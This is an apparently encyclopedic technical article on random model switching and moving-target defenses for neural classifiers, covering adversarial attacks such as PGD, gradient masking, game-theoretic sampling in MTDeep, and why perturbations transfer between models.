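# Random model switching and moving-target defenses for neural classifiers

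## Adversarial examples, moving-target defense and random model switching

Random model switching defends a neural classifier against inputs that an attacker has deliberately altered. The defender trains several classifiers for the same task and picks one at random to answer each query. The attacker may know every classifier but cannot know which one will process the input. The idea comes from moving-target defense, a family of network security methods that keep changing a system's configuration so that what an attacker learns about it goes out of date. Switching protects less when the classifiers tend to make the same mistakes.

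### Classifiers, perturbations and budgets

A neural classifier is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. It takes an input such as an image and returns a score for each possible label, and the label with the highest score is its answer. During training, a loss function measures how badly the scores match the correct label, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Many experiments on adversarial attacks use CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel colour images with ten labels, such as airplane, cat and truck. A CIFAR-10 classifier takes in 3,072 colour values and returns ten scores.

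An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to an input $x$, made to cause a wrong label. Its size is usually limited by a budget, $\varepsilon$. In the most common version, no single colour value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, and a standard choice is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget allows each value to change by at most eight steps, about 3% of the range. A person still sees the same object in the altered image. Outside the laboratory, attackers can use cruder methods. *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2019) recounts demonstrations in which small stickers misled a road-sign classifier and the lane detector of Tesla's Autopilot.

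To find a perturbation, the attacker turns the training procedure around. The weights stay fixed, and the attacker changes the input so as to raise the loss. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), does this in repeated small steps:

$$\delta^{(k)} = \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta^{(k-1)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sgn}(g),\; -\varepsilon,\; \varepsilon\big)$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Its sign gives the direction in which to change each colour value to increase the loss, and the sign function keeps only that direction. The step size is $\eta$, and clipping moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. The first $\delta$ is typically a random point inside the budget. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a colour value that starts unchanged and is pushed in the same direction each time reaches its limit after four steps. Dbouk and Shanbhag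 (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, note that attacks of this kind can make an undefended network mislabel every image in a test set.

At each step, adversarial training perturbs the images to attack the current network, then updates the weights on the perturbed images with their correct labels. It is slow because every update needs several attack steps, and it usually reduces accuracy somewhat on unaltered inputs. Dbouk and Shanbhag nevertheless called it, in 2022, the strongest empirical defense to have held up over time, and it is the baseline that any switching scheme has to beat.

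Researchers compare defenses by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a system still labels correctly under a stated attack and perturbation budget. A weak attack leaves robust accuracy high even if the classifier is vulnerable to stronger ones. Ideally, researchers would measure adversarial risk, the expected error under the worst perturbation within the budget, but nobody can generally compute it exactly for large networks. They instead report accuracy under the best attack they have. This figure can overstate a defense's robustness, and a stronger attack can only lower it.

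Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the models and their weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only send queries and see the answers, but can train a substitute model on those answers and attack the substitute. Under random model switching, a white-box attacker knows the weights of every classifier and the probability that the defender draws each one, so only the outcome of the draw is secret. This is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

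### Moving targets in networks and web servers

Moving-target defense is based on the view that nobody can build a perfectly secure system and that the defender should therefore keep changing the part attackers touch (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2019, in their survey *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense*). The concept took its modern form around 2009, when a US federal research programme on networking and information technology promoted it. Its roots go back to the 1970s and *n*-version programming, in which teams independently write the same program in the hope that the versions will fail on different inputs.

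A defender has to decide what to move, how, and when. Some systems keep changing their machines' IP addresses, so that a map of the network soon goes out of date. Others move a service between port numbers, or rotate a web application through virtual machines running different Linux distributions so that each operating system is exposed for less time. The moves can follow a schedule or respond to an alarm. Frequent moves cost money and can interrupt service, but if the system moves too rarely, an attacker has time to scan it and break in.

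This works because reconnaissance goes stale, as with the changed addresses, and because an exploit usually fits only one configuration. *Toward a Moving Target Defense for Web Applications*, by Taguinod, Doupé and colleagues, gives examples of the second reason. MySQL and PostgreSQL are both database systems that use the query language SQL, but MySQL accepts double quotation marks around values while PostgreSQL reserves them for the names of fields and tables. Text that exploits one system's quoting rules to insert commands into a query may therefore do nothing on the other. Likewise, PHP code that an attacker inserts will not run in an application that the defender has translated into Python. Taguinod and colleagues state that moving-target defense limits the exposure of vulnerabilities but does not directly remove them.

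How often does an exploit really fit just one configuration? Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance*, went through the US National Vulnerability Database for 1994 to 2011 and counted which flaws affected more than one of eleven server operating systems. OpenBSD had 153 recorded flaws and Windows 2003 had 560, and they shared two. NetBSD and Ubuntu shared none. Windows 2000 and Windows 2003, on the other hand, shared 265, because the later system inherited much of its predecessor's code. Once Garcia and colleagues left out bundled applications and counted only flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely, 130 flaws affected exactly two systems, 43 affected three, and a single one affected six. That last flaw lay in how the systems handled TCP, the basic protocol of internet traffic, which they all have to support. (A shared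 flaw may still need a separate exploit on each system; Garcia and colleagues took the pessimistic view that it does not.)

So the premise holds well when the alternatives were developed separately and poorly when they share code or a specification. Cho and colleagues also warn that shuffling can achieve little when there are only two versions of a program to choose from.

When a defender switches among classifiers instead of operating systems, the alternatives all learn the same task, often from the same images and with similar architectures, and their flaws are learned rather than programmed. Random model switching depends on each adversarial perturbation fooling only one classifier, as an SQL injection written for MySQL works only on MySQL. Song and colleagues doubted that this holds for small collections. They remarked that an attacker might well construct one input that misleads all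 the networks in an earlier scheme that switched among three to six known ones. A single perturbation within the budget that fools several classifiers at once is called a common perturbation. A perturbation computed on one model transfers if it happens to fool another.

### One classifier per query, or all of them

Call the set of trained classifiers the pool and each classifier in it a member. A randomized ensemble answers each query with one member, and member $i$ gives the answer with a fixed sampling probability $\alpha_i$; the probabilities add up to one. The draw must not depend on the input, since otherwise an attacker could steer it. Dbouk and Shanbhag write the expected accuracy on an input $x$ with correct label $y$ as

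$$L(x, y, \alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \alpha_i \,\mathbb{1}\{f_i(x) = y\}$$

where $M$ is the number of members, $f_i(x)$ is the label that member $i$ gives, and the bracketed term is 1 if that label is correct and 0 otherwise. In words, add up the sampling probabilities of the members that get the input right. If three members have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a perturbation fools only the first, expected accuracy on that input is 0.5. The attacker's task is to find the perturbation within the budget that makes this sum as small as possible. Robust accuracy for a randomized ensemble is the average of the sum over the test set, taken at the perturbations that the attack produced.

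For any one perturbation, the ensemble's accuracy is a weighted average of its members' accuracies, so it never exceeds the best member's. The defender can gain only because the attacker must choose one perturbation before the model is drawn. This hurts the attacker if the perturbations that fool member 1 don't fool member 2, and vice versa. If one perturbation fools every member and the attacker finds it, the sum in the formula drops to zero and the random draw makes no difference.

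A deterministic ensemble uses the same pool differently. It runs every member on each query and combines the outputs into one answer, for instance by majority vote. The two react differently to a perturbation that succeeds only in part. Take three members with equal sampling probabilities, and suppose that the fooled members agree on the same wrong label:

| Members fooled | Randomized ensemble, expected accuracy | Majority vote, accuracy |
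|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 of 3 | 67% | 100% |
| 2 of 3 | 33% | 0% |
| 3 of 3 | 0% | 0% |

Neither the vote nor the randomized ensemble is better in every case. The vote withstands a perturbation that fools one member but fails when two are fooled, while the randomized ensemble loses a third of its accuracy for each member fooled. The attacker's task also differs, because a deterministic ensemble is a single fixed function that an attacker with the weights can treat as one large network.

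The randomized ensemble has a clear advantage in computation. If all members have the same architecture, a query takes one run of one network, however large the pool, while the vote takes $M$ runs. The defender still has to train and store every member either way. Song and colleagues, who took the deterministic approach for cameras in cars and other small devices, found that running their models simultaneously on an embedded graphics board brought little speed-up. They instead ran the models one after another and stopped as soon as the answers were conclusive, which cut the time by a factor of up to five. Running only one network per query is attractive to a defender with limited computing power, provided the randomized ensemble does give the protection of several.

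### Gradient masking

Gradient masking makes a defense look strong by breaking the attack without removing the classifier's errors. For example, a defender might round the input coarsely before the network sees it. The gradient through the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow and stays at its starting point, and the measured robust accuracy is high. The network still mislabels inputs within the perturbation budget, and an attacker can find them by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients.

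Randomness can produce the same illusion. Suppose a pool has two equally likely members, and an evaluator runs PGD on the live system, so each step uses the gradient of whichever member the system draws. Member 1's gradient might make a pixel brighter at one step, and member 2's might make it darker at the next. After many such steps the perturbation may have gone nowhere, so both members still label the image correctly and the evaluator records 100% accuracy on this input. Yet the same number of steps against member 1 alone might have fooled that member. That attack would then succeed on at least half of all queries, so the true accuracy on this input under attack would be at most 50%.

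Defenses that randomly resize the input or randomly drop some of the network's internal activations disturb PGD in the same way. Attackers normally respond by averaging over the randomness when they compute the gradient. With a finite pool of models, this is easy because they can compute the average exactly.

Higher robust accuracy can come from the benefit of commitment or from masking that only makes a defense look robust, and it takes a better attack to distinguish the two. Evaluators therefore try to use adaptive attacks, which they design with knowledge of the particular defense, but these can also miss weaknesses. Dbouk and Shanbhag cite Tramèr and colleagues, who in 2020 defeated thirteen defenses from leading conferences, although most of the papers had already included adaptive attacks.

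### From spam filters to deep networks

The idea that randomness might help a classifier predates work on deep networks. In 2006, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues suggested that a defender could randomize the boundary between classes. Biggio, Fumera and Roli formalized this suggestion and tested it on spam in *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation* (2008).

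They modelled a game in which the spammer gains something when a message gets through and loses something for each change to it. In one example, two filters are equally likely to be in use, and getting a message through is worth 5. A modest rewrite reduces the spammer's payoff by 3 and fools only the first filter, while a heavy rewrite reduces it by 6 and fools both. A spammer who knows that the first filter is in use makes the modest rewrite and comes out 2 ahead. A spammer who knows only the odds can expect to lose 0.5 on the modest rewrite and 1 on the heavy one. So the spammer leaves the message alone, and the first filter catches it.

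Biggio and colleagues used SpamAssassin, an open-source filter that adds up the scores of many small rules, 619 in this case. They computed 100 sets of weights for the rules by training on different random samples of e-mail, and had the filter use one set, picked at random with equal probability. The simulated spammer knew all 100 sets. On 55,419 test messages, the filter missed 0.97% of spam when the spammer changed nothing, 19.55% when the spammer knew which set was in use, and 11.21% when the spammer knew only that each set was equally likely. The share of legitimate mail that the filter blocked stayed at 0.69% throughout, since the spammer altered only spam. Hiding the choice removed a bit under half of the increase in missed spam, but the filter still missed more than ten times as much spam as it did without an attack. Biggio and colleagues also warned that a defender who randomizes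 too widely will end up drawing poor classifiers.

The result does not carry over to images as it stands. The spammer lowered rule scores directly, without rewriting any e-mails, and incurred a penalty equal to the reduction. This penalty helped protect the filter, because an uncertain spammer sometimes found the attempt not worth making. In the usual setting for adversarial images, changes within the budget carry no penalty, so the attacker has no reason to hold back. If rewrites carried no penalty in the two-filter example, the spammer would pick the heavy one, which fools both filters, and randomizing would give no protection.

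Researchers brought moving-target defense to deep networks from web security. Taguinod, Doupé and two colleagues proposed it for web applications in 2015. The following year, the same four worked with Vadlamudi, Sengupta and others (2016) to apply game theory to the defense in *Moving Target Defense for Web Applications using Bayesian Stackelberg Games*. Two of the newer members of that team then helped extend the idea to image classifiers. In *MTDeep*, Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017) proposed keeping a pool of deep networks and drawing one at random for each image.

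## What is switched and how the choice is made

A defender who switches models at random has to decide what the alternatives are and how often to use each one. Sengupta and colleagues put whole networks of different types into the MTDeep pool and calculated the sampling probabilities by solving a game between defender and attacker. Most later work samples uniformly and concentrates on the alternatives themselves. Some defenses train each network to resist attacks crafted against the others. Others store interchangeable parts that combine into hundreds of different networks.

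### Whole networks

In *MulDef*, Srisakaokul, Yang and colleagues (2018) built a pool of up to five networks, training each new one against attacks on the earlier ones. They started with an ordinary network, computed adversarial perturbations against it, and trained a second network of the same architecture on the original images plus some of the perturbed ones, correctly labelled. The third network's training set also included images perturbed to fool the first two, and later networks followed the same pattern. Each query went to one network, chosen uniformly at random. With this training, most perturbed images fooled no more than one of the five networks. When they trained each network only against its immediate predecessor, most fooled two or three.

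No member learns to resist attacks on itself. On MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, a PGD attack on any one member pushed that member's accuracy below 1%, while the others still labelled 92% to 97% of the same images correctly. Under the most damaging of these attacks, the pool kept 73.5% accuracy. The random draw alone would give roughly this result, since it sends one query in five to the attacked member and the rest to members that are right about 95% of the time. On CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of about 13/255, the pool kept 55.9% accuracy, compared with 15.2% for the ordinary network alone.

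Srisakaokul and colleagues then ran PGD on the sum of all five members' losses. Accuracy fell to 22.4% on MNIST and 22.7% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure is only 7.5 points better than the undefended network, while the defense takes five times the storage and loses about three points of accuracy on unaltered images. Most of the apparent protection had come from the attacker aiming at one member at a time. A larger pool would not have helped much, because accuracy stopped rising at seven to ten members even against attacks on single members.

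Another option is to make each member robust. In *AdvMS*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) adversarially trained several copies of one architecture from different random weights and switched among them. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images and switching uses more memory, and they reasoned that a defender could limit both drawbacks by using some of each method. With five members, a PGD attack on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 succeeded about 25% of the time, and accuracy on unaltered images dropped by less than 3 points. Adversarial training alone lowered accuracy by 15 points to reach the same attack success rate. The combination also outperformed either method alone when the attacker averaged the gradient over the random draw. Adding a second member helped most, and each further member helped less.

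The network's robust accuracy is at most about 64%, even though the attack success rate is only 25%. In the same group's earlier work, this small network classified about 79% of unaltered images correctly after ordinary training. Adversarial training lowers that by 15 points to about 64%, and accuracy under attack can't be higher than accuracy on unaltered images. The success rate must therefore either leave out images that the network already mislabels or count only attacks that produce one particular wrong label. In both cases it is lower than the error rate under attack.

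### Blocks inside one network

Storing many whole networks takes a lot of memory. In *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) got more variety from the same storage by splitting a network into consecutive blocks and keeping several versions, or channels, of each block. For each query, a random switch picks one channel in every block, and the chosen channels form a complete network, or path. Two blocks with $N_1$ and $N_2$ channels give $N_1 \times N_2$ paths, so two blocks of 30 channels each give 900 paths for the storage of 30 networks.

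Every path has to work, and training 900 networks separately would take far too long. Wang and colleagues therefore train one block at a time, starting with the first. They train $N_1$ complete networks independently, keep the first block of each and freeze its weights. Then they train $N_2$ versions of the second block while the first block keeps switching at random, so each new channel learns to work with any of the first block's outputs. The training time grows with the number of channels, not the number of paths.

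On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, PGD succeeded 51.1% of the time against the 900-path network, and a variant with a different loss function succeeded 54.5% of the time. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by 0.48 points. The same attacks always succeeded against defenses that drop activations or add noise. All the attacks were targeted, so they counted as successes only if the network gave a wrong label the attacker had chosen in advance. Getting the network to give any wrong label at all is easier.

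The 900 paths are not worth 900 separate networks, because paths that share a channel are likely to share its weaknesses too. An experiment in the appendix of the same paper shows how little some of the extra paths add. Wang and colleagues kept five channels per block, with the same total number of weights, and divided the network into one, two or three blocks. These are the success rates of the targeted attack:

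| Budget | 1 block, 5 paths | 2 blocks, 25 paths | 3 blocks, 125 paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 16.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| 4/255 | 46.7% | 35.6% | 33.7% |
| 8/255 | 85.5% | 81.2% | 65.9% |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 78.8% | 78.7% | 74.9% |

With 25 paths, the attack succeeded 81.2% of the time at a perturbation size of 8/255, about four points less than with five paths. If each perturbation fooled only one path, the attack would have succeeded 4% of the time. Using 125 paths lowered the success rate more, but also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by almost four points.

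Even these rates may be too low, because the attack took steps of size 0.1. If that refers to pixel values between 0 and 1, as the paper's formulas suggest, each step is larger than the whole range the budget allows, which is about 0.06 wide. Clipping then moves every colour value to one end of that range at each step, so the final perturbation depends only on the last gradient. That is enough to beat a fixed network, but with 900 paths the last gradient comes from a single randomly drawn path, or from an average over ten if the attacker averages.

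Block switching is a simpler version of the same idea. In *Block Switching*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) used a single switching block with five channels, followed by one final layer that all the channels share. They first trained five complete networks, then replaced their final layers with a new shared one and trained the combined network for five more passes over the CIFAR-10 training images. They tested it with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that produces the wrong label the attacker wants. The attack always fooled the ordinary network, but it fooled the switching network only 22.2% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 21.0% on MNIST. With nine channels, the rate was 12.1%.

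These rates are close to one in five and one in nine, as you would expect if each perturbation fooled only one channel. That is likely because the attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works, which moves the image only just across one channel's boundary. The perturbations on CIFAR-10 were also small, with an average Euclidean length of 0.69, about the same as changing every colour value by 3/255. The one-block design in the table above is essentially block switching, and the attack on it succeeded 16.4% of the time at 2/255 and 85.5% at 8/255. Five channels seem to help a good deal against small perturbations but very little at the standard budget of 8/255.

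### Random committees

It is also possible to draw several members and let them vote. In the design by Tahayori, Saad and colleagues (2025), in *HybridMTD*, the pool has ten networks of various architectures. Each query goes to four of them, the majority decides, and a random choice breaks ties. There are 210 ways to pick four members out of ten, so this is a randomized ensemble whose members are 210 small deterministic ensembles. Each query costs four network runs instead of one. (Tahayori and colleagues say that larger committees would leave fewer combinations, but committees of five would give 252.)

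They tested the design on handwritten digits (MNIST), tweets, network connection records and heart signals. The largest gain on MNIST came against an attack that changes only the most influential pixels. It left a single network with 0.3% accuracy, a randomly drawn member with 74.6% and the committee with 94.9%. Some of the other attacks barely reduced any model's accuracy. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one PGD-style step the size of the full budget, left the undefended MNIST network at 98.2%, so the committee's 98.7% is weak evidence that the committee helps. On tweets, which the models sort into three sentiments, FGSM cut the single network to 19.7% and the committee to 22.2%, both worse than guessing. Tahayori and colleagues explain that perturbations made for particular members damaged most of the pool.

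The attacker in these tests knows all ten networks but attacks only four, because four will vote. Suppose the perturbation fools exactly those four and they agree on the wrong label. Of the 210 possible committees, 25 include three or four of the fooled networks and get the answer wrong, and 90 include exactly two and tie. Counting half the ties as correct, the committee is right two thirds of the time, compared with 60% for a single random member. An attacker who fools all ten networks fools every committee. Tahayori and colleagues leave attacks on more than four networks to future work and call that level of access unrealistic, but their white-box attacker already has it.

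*Dynamic Defense Approach for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2021) randomly chooses the number of networks, their architectures and the amount of random noise added to the image for every query. It keeps each committee of networks small, because a perturbation computed against one large committee is more likely to fool the next. All of these pools stay the same after deployment, whereas Song and colleagues generate new members on the device and *Morphence* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) retires the pool after a set number of queries.

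### Choosing the sampling probabilities

A uniform draw uses the weakest member as often as the strongest. Sengupta and colleagues point out that an attacker who watches the system long enough can work out the sampling probabilities and target the most vulnerable members, so they choose the probabilities to defend against such an attacker.

They set the problem up as a Bayesian Stackelberg game. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other sees it before responding. Here the defender commits to the sampling probabilities, and the attacker then picks the attack that does best against them. The game is Bayesian because the defender does not know whether a given query comes from a legitimate or a hostile user, only how likely each is. Call the share of hostile users $h$. The defender then chooses the sampling probabilities $\alpha_i$ to maximize

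$$(1-h)\sum_i \alpha_i\, c_i \;+\; h\,\min_{u}\sum_i \alpha_i\,(100 - e_{i,u})$$

where $c_i$ is member $i$'s accuracy on unaltered images, in per cent, and $e_{i,u}$ is its fooling rate, the percentage of test images that it mislabels under attack $u$. The first sum is the accuracy that legitimate users get. The second is the accuracy under attack, and the minimum is there because the attacker picks the worst attack for the defender. The attacker gains nothing by randomizing, since one of the available attacks is always at least as good as any mixture of them.

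The numbers $100 - e_{i,u}$ form the payoff matrix. Sengupta and colleagues revised their paper, and figures differ between versions. A poster that Sengupta and colleagues presented in 2019, for example, adds members that had trained on perturbations borrowed from other networks. The figures below come from the September 2017 version. The MNIST pool in that version has three members, a convolutional network, a multilayer perceptron and a hierarchical recurrent network, which process an image in quite different ways. The attacker has three options, each an FGSM attack computed against one of the members, with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives each member's accuracy in per cent and, in the last two rows, the expected accuracy of two randomized ensembles:

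| | Unaltered images | Attack on convolutional | Attack on perceptron | Attack on recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.1 | 11.6 | 47.5 | 74.7 |
| Perceptron | 98.3 | 36.4 | 2.0 | 38.1 |
| Recurrent network | 98.7 | 35.7 | 24.1 | 9.7 |
| Uniform draw | 98.7 | 27.9 | 24.5 | 40.8 |
| Draw with the game's probabilities | 98.8 | 29.2 | 29.2 | 29.2 |

When every user is hostile ($h = 1$), the best sampling probabilities are 0.274 for the convolutional network, 0.061 for the perceptron and 0.665 for the recurrent network. Against the attack on the convolutional network, expected accuracy is $0.274 \times 11.63 + 0.061 \times 36.37 + 0.665 \times 35.72$, or about 29.2%. The other two attacks give the same expected accuracy. If one attack did better, the attacker would use it, and the defender could improve accuracy by moving probability to the members that resist it.

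The recurrent network gets two thirds of the queries even though an attack made for it cuts its accuracy to 9.7%. The convolutional network resists that attack well, so it can compensate with a modest share of queries. Under the attack on the convolutional network, the recurrent network is right only 35.7% of the time, so it needs a large share to compensate for the other's errors. The perceptron adds only half a percentage point, since by the same matrix a pool of the other two reaches 28.7%.

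A defender who used only the best single member would have 11.6% accuracy under attack, and a uniform draw would have 24.5% under the worst of the three attacks. The game's probabilities raise this to 29.2%. Switching barely reduces accuracy in ordinary use, because the three members are nearly equally accurate on unaltered digits. If there are no hostile users, the best choice is always the convolutional network, but the matrix implies that mixing gives higher overall accuracy once slightly less than 2% of queries are hostile.

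In *A Moving Target Defense against Adversarial Machine Learning*, Roy, Chhabra and colleagues (2019) also used game theory to analyse switching, but among learning algorithms. They compared a rational attacker with attackers who choose less carefully, and concluded that planning for the rational one is enough in most scenarios.

### Differential immunity

Sengupta and colleagues use the term differential immunity for how unevenly attacks affect the members of a pool, and they measure it by

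$$\delta = \min_{u}\;\frac{\max_i e_{i,u} - \min_i e_{i,u} + 1}{\max_i e_{i,u} + 1}$$

For each attack, the numerator compares the highest and lowest fooling rates among the pool's members. Dividing by the highest rate lowers the score for attacks that do a lot of damage. The added 1s prevent division by zero and, among attacks that fool all members equally often, give lower scores to those with higher fooling rates. The pool's score is the lowest score of any attack. It is 1 if every attack has some member it never fools, and close to 0 if some attack fools all members almost all the time.

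In the MNIST pool, the attack on the convolutional network fools that network on 88.37% of images and the perceptron, which resists it best, on 63.63%. This gives the attack a score of $(88.37 - 63.63 + 1)/(88.37 + 1) \approx 0.29$. The attack on the perceptron scores 0.47 and the attack on the recurrent network 0.72. The pool's differential immunity is the lowest of the three scores, 0.29. Sengupta and colleagues were surprised that the attacks transferred so well between different architectures, and they left building pools that score higher without losing accuracy as an open problem.

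Differential immunity depends only on the most and least affected members for each attack. Suppose a pool has ten members and faces ten attacks, each of which always fools nine members and spares a different tenth one. Differential immunity is then a perfect 1, yet no choice of sampling probabilities gives more than 10% accuracy under the worst attack. A defender choosing between pools would learn more by solving the game for each pool.

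### A larger pool and a more robust one

For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Sengupta and colleagues used six published networks. The attacks were universal perturbations. Each is a single pattern, made for one network, that fools that network on most images it is added to. It changes no colour value by more than 10 steps out of 255. Under the worst of these attacks, four of the networks have between 16% and 22% accuracy and the other two have under 7%. Choosing among the networks with the game's probabilities gives 42%. According to their matrix, choosing uniformly would give 35%.

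The game assigns no queries to two of the six networks, and Sengupta and colleagues found that the gains level off as the pool grows. The extra robustness also lowers accuracy on unaltered images more than it did on MNIST. At these probabilities, that accuracy averages 91.7%, while the best network alone reaches 95.5%. They report a differential immunity of 0.34 for this pool, though applying their formula to their matrix gives 0.40.

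A repeat of the MNIST experiment used members adversarially trained with FGSM and also gave the attacker the Carlini-Wagner attack. Under the new attack, uniform switching did worse than not switching, mislabeling about 23% of images when the convolutional network alone mislabeled 20%. A defender who chooses the probabilities by the game can't do worse than the best member, because putting all the probability on that member is always allowed. In this matrix, sending about 60% of queries to the convolutional network and 40% to the perceptron would cut the error to 16%. But the Carlini-Wagner results come from only 20 test images, so each image counts for five percentage points, which is more than either the loss from uniform switching or this gain.

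### Attacks outside the matrix

With the non-adversarially trained pools, each column of the matrix is an attack that Sengupta and colleagues made for one member, and the attacker must use the same column for every image. An attacker with white-box access could instead try all three FGSM perturbations on each image and keep the one that fools members with the highest total sampling probability. Expected accuracy would then be at most 29.2%, and lower if the best attack differs between images. FGSM is also a weak attack, and PGD with the same budget would probably lower the accuracy in every column.

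The more serious gap is that the matrix has no column for a perturbation made to fool all the members at once, such as the one Srisakaokul and colleagues computed from the summed losses. If such an attack left each of the three MNIST members with 10% accuracy, expected accuracy would be 10% whatever the sampling probabilities, and the game's guarantee of 29.2% would no longer hold. The best probabilities against an attacker who can use any perturbation within the budget may also differ from the ones this game produces.

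## Why a perturbation made for one model fools others

Each attack in MTDeep's payoff matrix did the most damage to its own target, but it also hurt the other two networks, whose architectures are quite different. Transfer of this kind is as old as the study of adversarial examples in deep networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained two networks of different sizes on one half and a third network on the other, and all three mislabeled about 2% of unaltered test images. For each network they searched for the smallest perturbations that made it mislabel the whole test set, and then gave the perturbed images to the other two. They repeated the test with the same perturbations enlarged, and with random noise. The table gives the error rates of the networks that the attacker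 had not aimed at:

| Average change per pixel (scale from 0 to 1) | Network trained on the same half | Network trained on the other half | Any network, random noise of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 6–26% | 5–8% | 2–3% |
| 0.1 | 96–98% | 22–50% | 3% |

Random noise had almost no effect, so a perturbation's direction matters as well as its size. Sengupta and colleagues concluded from these results that training each member on its own share of the data does not make a pool differentially immune. That seems right, though splitting the data did help. Enlarged perturbations nearly always fooled another network trained on the same data, but fooled one trained on different data at most half the time. However, splitting the data leaves each member with fewer training images.

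Szegedy and colleagues could not explain why a perturbation made for one model fools others. They suggested that adversarial inputs might be extremely rare but close to every image, as rational numbers are close to every real number. This doesn't explain why two networks with no training images in common should make the same rare errors.

### Gradients that point the same way

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived an estimate of how much damage carries over. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss of member $j$ and $g_j$ its gradient with respect to the input $x$. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the loss rises by about $\delta \cdot g_j$, the sum over all pixels of the change in the pixel times the gradient at that pixel. Suppose the attacker works on member $i$ and the budget $\varepsilon$ limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation. To raise member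 $i$'s loss as fast as possible, the attacker moves the full distance straight along $g_i$, so $\delta = \varepsilon\, g_i / \lVert g_i \rVert$. Putting this into the expression for member $j$ gives

$$\ell_j(x+\delta) - \ell_j(x) \;\approx\; \varepsilon\,\frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\lVert g_i\rVert} \;=\; \varepsilon\,\lVert g_j\rVert\cos\theta_{ij}$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they point apart. The length of member $i$'s gradient drops out, because the attacker uses only its direction. A direct attack on member $j$ has a cosine of 1 and raises the loss by $\varepsilon\lVert g_j\rVert$, which is the most that any perturbation can achieve under this estimate.

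The loss of a two-label classifier can be defined as the score for the correct label with the sign reversed, so that the answer is wrong when the loss is above zero. If member $j$ has a loss of −1.5 on some image and a gradient of length 4, a direct attack with a budget of 0.5 raises the loss by 2, to 0.5, and member $j$ gets the image wrong. If the attacker uses member $i$'s gradient instead and the cosine between the two gradients is 0.8, the loss rises by 1.6, to 0.1, and the answer is still wrong. With a cosine of 0.05, the loss rises by only 0.1, to −1.4, and member $j$ still gets the image right by nearly the same margin as before.

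The cosine must be at least 0.75 here because a direct attack on member $j$ needs 75% of the budget. If it needed only a tenth of the budget, a cosine of 0.1 would be enough. Two random directions among the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. So perturbations can transfer between two undefended networks that are only somewhat more alike than chance, provided that the attacker has budget to spare.

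This explains why the perturbations of Szegedy and colleagues fooled other networks so much more often when they were enlarged. The smallest perturbation that fools one network stops just past that network's boundary, so it doesn't reach the boundary of a network where it lies slightly further out. The Carlini-Wagner attack on the block-switching network had the same limitation.

When the budget limits each colour value separately, the attacker moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of $g_i$. Each change raises member $j$'s loss where the two gradients have the same sign and lowers it where the signs differ, in proportion to the size of member $j$'s gradient there. Transfer therefore depends on agreement in sign instead of the cosine.

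The estimate treats the loss as linear, which is accurate only near the original image or for models with little curvature. Demontis and colleagues therefore added another factor, how much the loss surface of the attacker's model changes after retraining on a fresh sample of data. On a bumpy surface, the attack can climb a small peak that other models don't have.

They tested this on MNIST images of eights and nines, using six kinds of classifier, each in a simple and a complex version, with separate training images for the attacker's model and the target. The cosine between the two models' gradients correlated with how well attacks transferred. Within each kind that they could attack directly, the simple version had a shorter gradient and was harder to fool. Attacks made on the simple versions also transferred better on average, even when the attacker had only a fifth as much training data.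 Smoothing every model in a pool therefore shortens the gradients and makes each model harder to fool, but some of that gain may be lost because attacks made on one model transfer better to the others.

Using an unusual type of model doesn't reliably stop these perturbations either. Random forests combine many decision trees and have no gradient to attack, yet perturbations made for other models easily fooled them on the digits. In one tree, a branch depended on whether a single pixel was above 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. On a collection of Android apps, where the attacker could add at most 30 of 5,000 features to a malicious app, the forests resisted the attack much better because it changed too few features to affect all the trees.

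### Fragile features in the data

Why would the gradients of separately trained networks line up at all? Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, put it down to the data. They call any number computed from an image a feature, $f(x)$. With two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does after the worst perturbation within the budget:

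$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A feature can help a network classify images even if a small perturbation can reverse it. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns these fragile features along with robust ones. Two networks trained on similar images tend to learn the same fragile features, so a perturbation that reverses such a feature hurts both networks.

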